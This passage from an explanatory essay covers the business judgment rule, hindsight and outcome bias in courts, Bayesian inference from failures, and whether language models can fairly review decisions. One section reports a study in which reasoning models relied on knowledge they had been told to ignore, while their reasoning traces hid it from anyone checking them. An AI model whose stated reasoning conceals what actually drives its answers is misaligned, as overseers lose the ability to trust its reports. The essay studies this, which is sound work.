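Telman rejects the usual arguments for the rule and proposes keeping it only where a lawsuit would force a company to reveal its future business plans. Executive pay seldom involves such plans, so he would have let the court review Disney's contract with Michael Ovitz on the merits.

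### Two ways to control an agent

Courts do review the process directors follow, though it isn't obvious why they should if markets are enough, or if shareholders must live with the directors they elected. In *Auerbach v Bennett* (Jones, 1979), New York's highest court held that courts could not review the substance of a decision by a committee of directors to end a shareholders' lawsuit, but could ask whether the committee was independent and had investigated properly.

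Bratton and Sepe try to explain why courts draw the line there. They compare two ways a lawmaker might control an agent, such as a board choosing a project, when the lawmaker cares about everyone's welfare and the agent cares about its own.

In the process model, the lawmaker sets procedures in advance, and if the agent follows them, its decision stands whatever its merits. The lawmaker must decide how many procedures to require. With none, the agent is free to choose good projects but also to keep all the proceeds. Too many procedures stop the agent from taking much for itself but also from pursuing many good projects. The lawmaker should stop adding procedures when the next one would cost as much in lost opportunities as it would prevent in losses from self-dealing.

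In their merits model, the law requires no particular procedure, but the agent designs its own to help persuade an adjudicator that the project is good. Excellent and terrible projects are easy to judge, but the adjudicator can't be sure about those in between. For these, the agent might hire an independent expert to value the project, as a sign that it has nothing to hide. Each safeguard like this makes rejection less likely but leaves the agent less room to serve its own interests. The agent chooses the number of safeguards that suits it best, which may be fewer than the lawmaker would want, or more if the adjudicator makes many mistakes, the agent dislikes risk and it has a lot to lose from rejection.

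Bratton and Sepe also describe two mixed models. In the first, the agent must follow the required procedure and survive merits review. In the second, doing either is enough. The four models give different results for the food company, whose supplier was worth $50 million on the day of the vote.

| The board and the price | Process model | Merits model | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
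| Careful, $40 million | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Careful, $55 million | Stands | Falls | Falls | Stands |
| Careless, $40 million | Falls | Stands | Falls | Stands |
| Careless, $55 million | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Delaware law is closest to the last column, according to Bratton and Sepe. Directors who fail the process test can still try to prove that the deal was fair.

### No theory of value

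The last three columns require an adjudicator who can work out that the supplier is worth $50 million. Bratton and Sepe argue that courts generally can't do this, so they review process instead. Courts lack what Bratton and Sepe call a theory of value, a set of general propositions from which a judge could deduce whether a deal was worth doing. Market prices could fill the gap if markets were complete, roughly meaning that people could trade claims on every possible future event. Real markets are incomplete, so prices are an unreliable guide.

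A judge then has to ask what would have happened if the directors had acted differently. The food company might have been better off without buying the supplier. If it had relied on a short contract instead, it might have been worse off, but a short contract and a second supplier might have left it better off. Bratton and Sepe argue that a judge can't use economics to decide which alternative to compare against. Experts can't settle it either, because they can choose among models that give opposite answers. In one model, the threat of a takeover helps shareholders by disciplining managers, while in another it hurts them by discouraging long-term investment. A judge who isn't an economist has little basis for choosing between the two.

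Judges are much more comfortable assessing procedure. They can tell whether a majority approved a deal, and they know why a vote by uninformed shareholders shouldn't count. Bratton and Sepe cite appraisal cases as support. In these cases, shareholders ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares after a merger. The statute requires the court to value the company, but Delaware's judges now tend to accept the merger price if the process behind it was sound.

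This is a plausible explanation of why judges behave as they do, but it doesn't show that they are right. Bratton and Sepe describe process as a comfort zone for lawyers and decline to claim that the law has evolved towards efficiency. A judge could check even more easily how long a board meeting lasted, but that wouldn't make length a good test. Process review is worth doing only if the procedures lead to better decisions or make it harder for directors to enrich themselves.

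If Bratton and Sepe are right about value, it is hard to show that procedures lead to better decisions, because nobody can tell which decisions were good. The lawmaker in their process model has the same problem, since setting the right number of procedures requires knowing what the lost opportunities were worth. Researchers might make progress by comparing many companies over many years, although Bratton and Sepe warn that such studies are hard to do well. The argument for procedures that prevent self-dealing is stronger. Bratton and Sepe treat an agent who diverts the company's cash as an easy case that a court can recognize without a theory of value.

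Courts may not need a complete theory of value to catch large mistakes. Suppose the experts disagree over whether the customer's chance of renewing was 70% or 90%, which would put the supplier's value somewhere between $45 million and $55 million. A judge couldn't say whether $50 million was too much to pay, but $100 million clearly would be, since the supplier would be worth only $60 million even if renewal were certain. Uncertainty about value is a good reason to give directors a wide margin for error, which is roughly what the law of waste does, but not to ignore the merits altogether. Yet Bratton and Sepe suggest that Delaware may be ready to move to a system based purely on process.

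Such a system could be very easy to satisfy. Bratton and Sepe write that a reviewing court confirms that the board had information, but does not judge how good the information or the board's analysis was. If the board's lawyers check "the informational boxes", the board is fully protected. Such a court might even clear a board that commissioned all the right reports and ignored them.

### A rule for shareholders

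Even if the arguments for deference work for directors, they may not work for anyone else. Legal scholars have proposed treating friends, parents and politicians as fiduciaries, people legally required to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. Strict duties would be too burdensome in these relationships, so the scholars suggest softening the duties with a version of the business judgment rule. Velasco thinks these scholars misunderstand the rule.

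In his view, all the usual reasons for the rule are based on shareholders' interests. Shareholders gain when directors take more risks and when fallible judges interfere less, while directors and judges benefit only incidentally. In most other relationships, the person protected by a duty would probably want it enforced and the person who owed it would object, so deference would help the wrong one. Shareholders can also spread the risk of bad directors across many companies, but a child can't spread the risk of bad parents. Politicians generally face no personal liability for their official acts, so they don't need such a rule.

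The rule also relaxes only the duty of care. Friends often have to choose between their own interests and each other's, which raises questions of loyalty. A company can handle a conflict of interest by asking independent directors or shareholders to approve the transaction, but most friendships have nobody comparable to ask.

Velasco would extend the rule to another relationship only if strict duties can be enforced there and enforcing them less strictly would benefit the people they protect. Both conditions would apply to AI agents as much as to parents. Partnerships and other forms of business meet them fairly easily.

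He doesn't rule out deference on other grounds, such as respect for a decision-maker's discretion. He is warier of relying on judges' lack of expertise. Judges are experts only in law, so that argument "proves too much" and would support deference in almost every kind of case. Yet judges have so far been willing to assess decisions about surgery. Defenders of the argument would have to show that judges are worse at assessing some kinds of decisions than others.

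## Experiments on hindsight bias and outcome bias

Courts defer to directors partly because they doubt that anyone can judge a decision fairly after seeing it fail. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s and found that people judge failed decisions more harshly, even when told to ignore the failure, and that two different biases, hindsight bias and outcome bias, cause this.

### Two ways to misjudge a failed purchase

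Hindsight bias means overestimating how likely or foreseeable an event was after learning that it happened. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes several forms: people feel that they knew the outcome all along, overestimate how likely it had been, and remember their own predictions as closer to the truth than they were. Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by its result even when the result adds no relevant information.

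Either bias can occur without the other. Suppose the food company's careful board pays $40 million for the supplier, and the customer then goes bankrupt. A reviewer with only hindsight bias decides that the directors should have seen a 50% chance of renewal, when the evidence supported 80%. At 50% the supplier would have been worth $35 million, so the reviewer reasons correctly from a wrong estimate and faults the board for overpaying. A reviewer with only outcome bias accepts the 80%, agrees that the supplier was worth $50 million, and still marks the decision down because the company lost money.

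Hindsight bias is most likely to change the verdict when the decision was close. At $40 million, the purchase made sense as long as the chance of renewal was above 60%. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) cites an estimate by the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski that hindsight adds 15% to the perceived probability of an event. If that means 15 percentage points, the chance of losing the customer would seem to have been 35% instead of 20%, and the supplier would seem to have been worth $42.5 million, still more than the board paid. If the board had paid $45 million, the same error would have made a good purchase look like a mistake.

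### A war, an operation and a flood

*Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (Rachlinski, 2000) describes the first well-known experiment on hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff ran in 1975. Students read about the lead-up to a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century. Fischhoff told each of four groups a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace treaty, or a stalemate without one. He then asked them what odds they would have given each ending if they hadn't known the result. A fifth group gave odds without hearing any result. Students who had heard a particular ending rated it as more probable than the other students did. Since the four groups heard incompatible endings, the real history can't explain the pattern.

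The usual explanation for hindsight bias is that people learn from an outcome without noticing. A student who hears that the British won may conclude that better weapons matter more than knowing the terrain. Even if the student sets the result aside, the new belief remains and makes a British victory look likely.

By 2000 psychologists had run nearly 130 experiments on hindsight bias, and Rachlinski reported that every published test had reproduced it. Experts show it too. In a 1988 study that Peters describes, doctors and medical students ranked five possible diagnoses for real cases. Only 30% of those who didn't know the correct diagnosis ranked it first, compared with 50% of those who knew it and tried to answer as if they didn't. The average effect can be fairly modest. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome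 a probability of about 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions.

To isolate outcome bias, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told everyone in a 1988 study, also described by Peters, that 8% of patients die from a certain heart bypass operation. People who then read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision to operate significantly higher than people who read that it had failed. Both groups had been told the risk, so a mistaken estimate of it can't easily explain the difference.

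*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a larger version of this experiment. People rated the physician's decision from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one). The average was 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died. In a later round of the survey, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. In this version, the risk of death was 8% in the story where the patient lived and 2% in the story where he died, so people gave the lower rating to the decision with the better odds. All of the averages were still on the favorable side of the scale.

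*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports the experiment closest to a lawsuit, in which 76 Stanford students heard half-hour recordings with slides. Twenty-five of them acted as a city planning committee deciding whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter, in case ice or debris caught under it and flooded the riverbank. The watchman would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the city should hire him if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. Six of the 25 students (24%) chose to hire him.

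The other 51 students acted as jurors. They heard nearly identical testimony, but also learned that the city had hired nobody and that a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge and flooded a bakery. The judge told them to estimate the risk from what the city knew when it decided. Even so, 29 of them (57%) held the city responsible.

The case was fairly close. According to one witness, the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years (about 8%), though never as high as the new bridge. That doesn't show how likely a jam was, and Kamin and Rachlinski accept that the committee may have underestimated the danger. Peters notes that researchers hadn't tested whether foresight or hindsight gives the more accurate estimate. But courts are supposed to judge people by what seemed reasonable beforehand, so the city could complain of unfairness whichever is more accurate.

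With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from roughly 11 to 55 percentage points. The students also judged alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. A trial may also put people in a mood to blame someone, which a planning meeting doesn't. Rachlinski says three later studies replicated the result.

### Warnings, alternatives and hiding the outcome

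Kamin and Rachlinski also tested whether a warning would help. The judge told about half of the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The defense lawyer also asked these jurors to imagine that the flood had never happened. Of the 25 jurors who were warned, 14 held the city responsible, compared with 15 of the 26 who were not. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of 20 percentage points, so it can't rule out that warnings help somewhat. But earlier researchers had also had little success with warning people, urging them to try harder and paying them for accuracy.

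Thinking about other outcomes can reduce hindsight bias if people have to do it in detail. In the experiments where this worked, participants had to write down reasons another outcome might have happened or list the facts that pointed to each possible result. Kamin and Rachlinski only asked jurors to imagine alternatives, which the jurors may not have done, and suggest a verdict form that would make jurors write the alternatives out. Rachlinski later doubted that courts could use such methods, because they differ so much from how judges and juries normally work.

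People may be better at correcting for hindsight than these failures suggest. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, some people gave a hindsight estimate first, averaging 58.85%. When then asked for a foresight estimate, they gave an average of 49.22%, about the same as foresight estimates in the experiment generally, even though they still knew the outcome. However, it is easier to adjust an estimate when asked for a second one than to notice, unprompted, that a judgment needs adjusting while reaching a verdict.

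The surest remedy is to hide the outcome, but a court can hardly hide that something went wrong, because that is why there is a lawsuit. It can hide how bad the harm was by splitting the trial, so that jurors decide who was at fault before they hear about the damages. Peters cites an experiment with mock juries in which defendants won more often under this arrangement, although the plaintiffs who won received more money.

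Peters prefers remedies like this to rules that favor defendants. Features of real trials, such as group discussion and higher stakes, might weaken hindsight bias. Jurors also tend to distrust plaintiffs' motives, which may already offset some of the bias. If so, correcting only for hindsight could make verdicts less accurate.

### Why directors and not doctors

Rachlinski argues that courts adapted to hindsight bias long before psychologists measured it. People who know that an event happened can't reliably estimate how likely it was beforehand, so courts try to avoid asking for the estimate. Sometimes they exclude evidence that nobody could have had at the time, such as repairs the defendant made after an accident. At other times they rely on a standard that existed before the accident, such as a safety regulation or a trade custom. Rachlinski counts the business judgment rule among these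 adaptations. It spares judges from having to work out what a supplier was worth on the day of the vote, though it doesn't make them any better at doing so.

Rachlinski's account offers an answer to Telman's objection that courts review surgeons but not directors. Under the law as Rachlinski describes it, doctors are not liable if their treatment followed prevailing medical custom. A court can compare an operation with how surgeons usually perform it, but no custom determines whether a food company should buy a particular supplier for $40 million. Doctors and directors both get some protection from hindsight, and directors get more because courts have no custom to hold them to.

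Custom protects doctors less than it might seem to, because expert witnesses usually describe it after the harm has happened. In a study that Peters cites, anesthesiologists, the kind of people who would testify about good care, reviewed 21 cases in which patients had been injured. Their ratings of the care as appropriate fell by 31% when they read that the injury was permanent instead of temporary.

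The psychologist Hal Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani compared doctors and corporate directors in 1994. According to Peters, they considered judging doctors by a good-faith standard similar to the business judgment rule, but recommended split trials instead. One good reason to treat doctors differently is that patients, unlike shareholders, can't spread their risk.

Rachlinski admits that trust law is a problem for his theory. A trustee who invests someone else's money faces the same danger from hindsight as a director, yet courts have often judged trustees by how their investments turned out. For a long time, English trustees were safe only if they bought investments from a short approved list, which at first included only government bonds. If they bought anything else and it lost money, they had to make up the loss.

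Rachlinski thinks that judges notice hindsight bias more readily in juries than in themselves, so they guard against it in the kinds of cases that juries usually decide. That would explain how courts treat trustees, whose cases judges usually decide alone. But it doesn't explain the business judgment rule very well, since Delaware's Court of Chancery has no juries either. Perhaps Delaware's judges are unusually aware of their own limits, or the rule may owe more to the other arguments for deference, such as the fear of making directors too cautious. Rachlinski also warns that courts can overreact to hindsight bias, or use it as an excuse to dismiss lawsuits they dislike.

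### Language models as judges

A company could have a language model review its directors' or its AI agents' decisions instead. There is evidence that models have similar biases, though much of it is indirect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight experiments from human psychology on GPT-4 and other models of the time. In the experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility, the models showed a much larger effect than people do. The models tested in both studies are now old.

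Model judges can also show a bias similar to outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and checks only whether the final answer is right. A judge with this bias would approve the careless board's purchase if the customer renewed.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows works about as badly as telling a juror to do so. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 had been settled before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. Another 276 were settled too late for any model to know. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. A model that obeyed should have done equally well on both sets, but the models did much better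 on the questions whose answers they had probably seen. The instruction removed only 48% of this advantage overall, ranging from 91% on business questions to 33% on politics and geopolitics.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could know, the two did about equally well.

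Models trained to reason at length were worse at setting aside what they knew from after the cutoff date, although 98.8% of their reasoning traces contained no reference to anything after it. Someone who checked only the traces would have thought that these models had followed the instruction to ignore that knowledge. The experiment tested forecasts rather than judgments of other people's decisions, but a reviewer who has to work out what a board should have expected faces much the same task.

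### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Unlike a juror, a model can put the question to a copy of itself that never learned the outcome. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tried this with race and gender instead of outcomes. They asked two older models to decide on loans, promotions and similar matters, with and without those details about the person. Telling the models to ignore the details moved their answers further from the ones they gave when they didn't know them. Asking the models what they would have decided if they hadn't known moved the answers even further. For GPT-4.1, the average distance from the blind answer rose from 3.85 to 9.24 on the study's scale.

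Christian and Mazor then let the models send questions to a fresh copy. A copy that never receives a detail can't be biased by it, and the models mostly accepted the copy's answer. But the models seldom used the option on their own, and when they did, they sometimes left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. It would be safer for whoever runs the review to remove the outcome before any model sees the file. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models reason about images containing text, similarly deletes the final answer before a model judge grades the reasoning, so that a correct answer can't earn credit for bad steps.

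Deleting the result may not be enough if someone wrote the rest of the file afterwards. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined medical AI tests based on hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write when the patient leaves. Models were much better at diagnosis when given case histories written with hindsight than when given only the information available when the patient arrived, although part of the difference may have other causes. An incident report on the food company's purchase would have the same problem, since its author would naturally dwell on the warning signs about the customer. The board papers from before the vote, or an agent's log cut off just before the result, would be fairer evidence.

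### When an agent learns from bad luck

Many AI agents review their work after a task and write a short lesson to read before the next one, so a biased review can affect what they do later. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 11 models and 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task offered two tools. The better one had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A model read about a previous run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full record of both tools, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

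When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read a lesson drawn from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The models could still see from the record which tool was better, so the lesson gave them no new evidence. Part of the effect may have been reasonable caution, because a recent failure can mean that a tool has broken. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the models read in the record that failures were independent one-off events.

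Good luck affected the models' choices far less than bad luck did. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% without. This is reassuring for anyone who shares Otto's worry about dumb luck, at least when the agent can see a long record of both tools. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the model was told to work out why the run had failed, which assumes that something was wrong with the run. Investigators who open a file only after a loss make much the same assumption.

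The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. A review procedure that works with one model may not work with another.

Nakayashiki first told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and not to treat one outcome as proof either way. This cut the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%, though it didn't help Mistral Large 4 at all. A second remedy, which gave the model the same instructions after successes as after failures and let it say that nothing needed to change, cut the rate to 3.1%. In all of these tasks, however, the failure really was bad luck, and Nakayashiki didn't test whether the same remedies would stop an agent from learning that a tool had broken.

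## What an outcome can properly show about a decision

A failure may be bad luck, but it may also be a sign that someone decided badly. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot and killed a driver because, he said, the driver reached into his coat as if for a gun. The driver had no gun. A federal appeals court held that this was irrelevant because the officer couldn't have known it when he fired. Witnesses disagreed about how the driver had moved, and the dissenting judges thought the absence of a gun could help jurors settle that question and decide whether to believe the officer. A man without a gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one.

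In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) sides with the dissenters and argues that courts dismiss results too readily. Bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, so a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision.

### One failed contract

An invented example shows how much evidence one failure provides. A supermarket chain lets each of its 1,000 store managers choose local growers. Nine in ten managers use a sound process to check growers, and the rest use a faulty one. Growers fail to deliver on 5% of contracts that follow a sound process and 15% of those that follow a faulty one. Head office learns that one manager's grower failed to deliver and wants to know how likely it is that the manager's process was faulty.

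Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds of a fault after the failure = odds before it × (chance of failure if faulty ÷ chance of failure if sound)

Before the failure, the odds that the process was faulty are 1 to 9. The fraction in brackets, known as the likelihood ratio, is 15% ÷ 5%, or 3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Counting contracts gives the same answer. If each manager signs one contract, the grower fails in 45 of the 900 signed after a sound process and 15 of the 100 signed after a faulty one. So 15 of the 60 failures follow a faulty process.

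The failure raised the probability of a fault from 10% to 25%, but the manager's process is still probably sound. A success would have lowered the probability only to 9%.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that this kind of argument is a probabilistic version of a well-known fallacy: a faulty process leads to failure, there has been a failure, so the process must have been faulty. Head office would commit that fallacy if it concluded from one failure that the manager was at fault. It can become more suspicious without committing the fallacy, as long as it takes account of how common sound processes are and how often they fail.

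The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. According to Wittlin, Judge Richard Posner and the law professor Edward Cheng have suggested starting civil cases at even odds, so that neither side has an advantage. One failure would then raise the probability of a fault to 75%, enough to find against the manager on the balance of probabilities. Wittlin prefers to start from how common the wrongdoing is, which gives a probability of 25% and the opposite verdict.

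Some failures are much stronger evidence of carelessness than others. Wittlin compares a patient who has a heart attack after surgery with one whose surgeon left a sponge inside. The heart attack is worse, but it also happens to careful surgeons' patients, and careful surgeons almost never leave sponges behind. If a careless team were 100 times as likely as a careful one to leave a sponge, finding one would raise the probability of carelessness from 10% to 92%.

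At the other extreme, a result can provide no evidence about a decision. Wittlin imagines a father who bets half of his children's money on black at roulette. Anyone can calculate that he had a 52.6% chance of losing, so whether he won is no evidence of whether he was prudent. Similarly, the food company's careful and careless boards bought the same supplier and faced the same 20% risk, so the customer's bankruptcy is no evidence of which board had read the papers. Results are evidence of a board's care when careless boards tend to buy worse businesses.

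### What the decision-maker knew

Reviewers rarely know the odds that precisely. Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that some of what looks like hindsight bias is a reasonable inference about what the decision-maker knew, if the decision-maker was in a position to know about the risk and now can't or won't disclose everything. For example, an accident suggests that a product's risk was high, and if it was, a manufacturer who knew the product well is more likely to have realized it.

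Sanchirico illustrates this with two urns, one holding 75 red balls and 25 black, and the other the reverse. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, shows one group a ball from it, and puts the ball back. A second group doesn't see the ball, so it should put the chance that the ball was red at 50%. The experimenter then draws another ball from the same urn in front of everyone, and it is red. There is now a 75% chance that the urn is the mostly red one. The second group should therefore raise its estimate that the first group saw a red ball to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. The second draw is evidence of what the first group saw, even though it can't have changed it.

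This complicates the experiments on hindsight. In Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge study, the city had built the bridge and operated it for months. Sanchirico points out that jurors could reasonably have inferred that the city knew more about the danger than the recording covered. Part of the gap between the jurors' judgments and the planning committee's may therefore reflect sensible reasoning, and if so, a correction that removed the whole gap would go too far. If jurors give this legitimate inference too little weight, hindsight bias could even make their verdicts more accurate.

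In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and argues that a result can be informative even to a reviewer who has the complete file, because it is often hard to tell what a body of evidence supports. Suppose you have all the data on a chemical but can't remember which of two formulas to use. One puts the risk of cancer at 99.9% and the other at 0.1%. If you learn that someone exposed to the chemical developed cancer, you have a reason to think the first formula was right. In the same way, a customer's bankruptcy might make a reviewer wonder whether the accounts had really shown a healthy business. Hedden accepts that people can still adjust their views too far.

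### Two hundred contracts

Repetition makes results far more informative. Suppose one manager has signed 200 contracts, each of which succeeds or fails independently of the others. About 10 will fail if the manager's process is sound and about 30 if it is faulty. If head office faulted every such manager with 20 or more failures, it would wrongly fault about 0.3% of those with sound processes and miss about 1.5% of those with faulty ones. An AI agent can often repeat a task 200 times, which a board buying a supplier can't do.

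Failures are often not independent. If all the growers farm in one valley, a single storm can ruin many contracts at once. In the extreme case where all 200 contracts succeed or fail together, 200 failures are no more informative than one, and the probability of a fault is still 25%. With a correlation of even 0.1 between contracts, 200 of them are about as useful for estimating the failure rate as 10 independent ones.

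Head office could compare the manager with others who buy from the same valley. If their growers failed too, the weather is probably to blame. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) warns that such comparisons can discourage people who work together from cooperating. The comparisons can also distort decisions. If an oil company shielded its executives' pay completely from changes in the oil price, they would have less reason to consider the price when they invest.

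Counting outcomes works badly for rare disasters. Suppose someone is poisoned in one contract in 10,000 under a sound process and three in 10,000 under a faulty one. The likelihood ratio is still 3, but a manager with a faulty process has a 94% chance of completing 200 contracts without poisoning anyone. A clean record of that length lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to 9.6%. Head office would need 100,000 contracts to expect 10 poisonings from a sound process and 30 from a faulty one.

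Results that arrive years later also reveal less about a decision, because other causes have had time to affect them. Suppose head office checks whether growers are still in business after several years, by which time unrelated events have ruined 30% of those that would otherwise have survived. The failure rates are then 33.5% after a sound process and 40.5% after a faulty one, and one failure raises the probability of a fault only to about 12%. By then, the manager may also have changed the process or left. Holmström nevertheless thinks that pay should depend on late results when they are informative, and he criticizes companies that in the 1990s let executives cash in their stock options too quickly.

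Finally, head office may look only at failures. If it knows that 25% of the managers in its failure files have faulty processes, that figure already accounts for their growers' failures. Counting the failure again would wrongly triple the odds a second time, giving 50%. Head office also needs to know how many contracts each manager signed, because a sound process would produce ten failures in 200 contracts and a faulty one would produce ten in about 67.

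### What an ideal contract would use

Economists have asked a related question about how to pay an agent to work hard when the principal can't observe effort, only a result that also depends on luck. If pay depends on the result, the agent has a reason to work but also bears the risk of bad luck, so the principal must pay more to compensate. The best contract rewards results that are more likely after high effort than after low effort and penalizes those that are less likely. The ratio of those two likelihoods determines the size of the reward or penalty.

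Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed when the contract should also use a second signal. This informativeness principle holds that the signal is valuable if, and only if, it provides information about the agent's effort beyond what the result already provides. In symbols, where x is the result, y the second signal and e the effort, y is worthless when

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

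Here f, g and h each give the probability of what comes before the bar, given what comes after it. The last term doesn't contain e, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about the effort from y.

Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the principal can find out which part broke, the principal should pay him more when that part was outside his control. An example from insurance shows when extra information is useless. If locking the doors makes a burglary less likely but has no effect on how much burglars take, the insurer can't tell from the size of the loss whether the owner locked the doors. The insurer should therefore charge the owner a fixed amount for any burglary and cover the rest.

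A very noisy signal can still be worth using, because the contract can give it little weight. By this reasoning, a chain that pays managers only for following a checklist, or only for their results, wastes the information in the other measure.

The principle assumes that the signal costs nothing to obtain and use, and it doesn't measure how valuable the signal is. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) points out that the principle compares a set of signals only with a larger set that contains it. If the chain can have only the checklist or the results, the principle therefore can't settle which to keep.

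Unlike a negligence verdict, a contract can also lower an agent's pay after a bad result without implying that he did anything wrong. In Holmström's model, the principal knows that the agent will work hard, because the contract makes it worthwhile. She still pays him less after a bad result, since otherwise he would have no reason to make the effort, and he can accept these terms in advance. A court that holds a director negligent declares that he did something wrong, and it shouldn't do so merely to keep other directors working hard.

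### Why a court may still exclude the result

A court may do better without evidence it would misuse, at least when that evidence is a single failure. Suppose a judge puts the chance that a manager's process was faulty at 10%, and then learns that the contract failed. If failure is three times as likely after a faulty process as after a sound one, the chance of a fault rises to 25%, and the judge should clear the manager. If hindsight leads the judge to treat failure as ten times as likely, the odds of a fault become 10 to 9, or 53%, and the judge wrongly finds against the manager. A judge who ignored the failure would stay at 10% and reach the right verdict.

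If 30 of 200 independent contracts fail, the process is almost certainly faulty, and ignoring the results would be a serious mistake. Wittlin notes that courts have been more willing to accept statistics from large samples than to draw conclusions from single results. She would have judges exclude a single result when the case is close, the result is weak evidence, and bias is likely to change the votes of jurors who wouldn't be persuaded by the result's true value as evidence. Overall, she thinks judges should admit single results more often than they do now.

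Wittlin accepts that lawmakers may exclude results from a whole class of cases for policy reasons. Her example is the business judgment rule, which she justifies as a way to encourage risk-taking.

Spamann (2016) disputes that justification in *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?*. Directors' pay often depends on share prices or profits, and investigating their decisions could in principle improve their incentives, including their incentives to take risks. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2016), he argues that only the high cost of litigation can justify excluding liability for bad decisions altogether. This argument depends on courts being able to set the right level of liability, which defenders of the rule doubt.

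### Trigger or verdict

Head office can use a failure as a reason to investigate a manager without treating it as proof of fault. The table assumes that each of the 1,000 managers has signed one contract and that an audit always reveals whether the process was sound.

| What head office does | Audits | Faulty processes caught | Sound processes faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults every manager whose grower failed | 0 | 15 | 45 |
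| Audits every manager whose grower failed | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Audits 60 managers at random | 60 | About 6 | 0 |
| Audits every manager | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Treating every failure as proof of a faulty process takes little work, but three-quarters of the managers blamed this way have done nothing wrong. Using failures to choose which decisions to review catches the same faulty processes without blaming anyone else, and it catches more than twice as many as the same number of random audits.

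Holmström's 1979 paper describes this arrangement as a conditional information system, in which the principal pays for further information only if the result is bad enough. The principal loses some information, but the savings can make up for it. In the example, the loss is large because 85 managers with faulty processes go undetected when their growers deliver. Adding random audits would catch a few of them.

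An auditor who knows that a contract failed may see faults that aren't there. If this happened with one in five of the 45 sound processes, head office would wrongly fault nine managers. Head office could reduce this risk by mixing files from failed and successful contracts and hiding the results from the auditor.

Company law already works partly in this way, since a loss usually prompts the lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

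Occasionally a result alone can be enough to support a finding of fault. Under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from an accident if negligence ordinarily causes accidents of that type. The surgical sponge left in a patient is a standard example. Wittlin explains that the doctrine dates from a time when injured people couldn't obtain the defendant's records. It put pressure on defendants to produce them, and she thinks that admitting evidence of bad results can still "smoke out" better evidence. After a failure, a manager who checked the grower properly can produce the file to show it, and head office has more reason to be suspicious if a manager should have a file but can't produce it.

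## Box-ticking and how people behave when judged on process

A manager who knows that head office may ask for the file on a failed grower has a reason to keep a good file. The manager may choose growers more carefully as a result, or may only write more. Psychologists have studied how people respond to this kind of scrutiny by telling them in advance that they will have to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability).

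### Having to explain a decision

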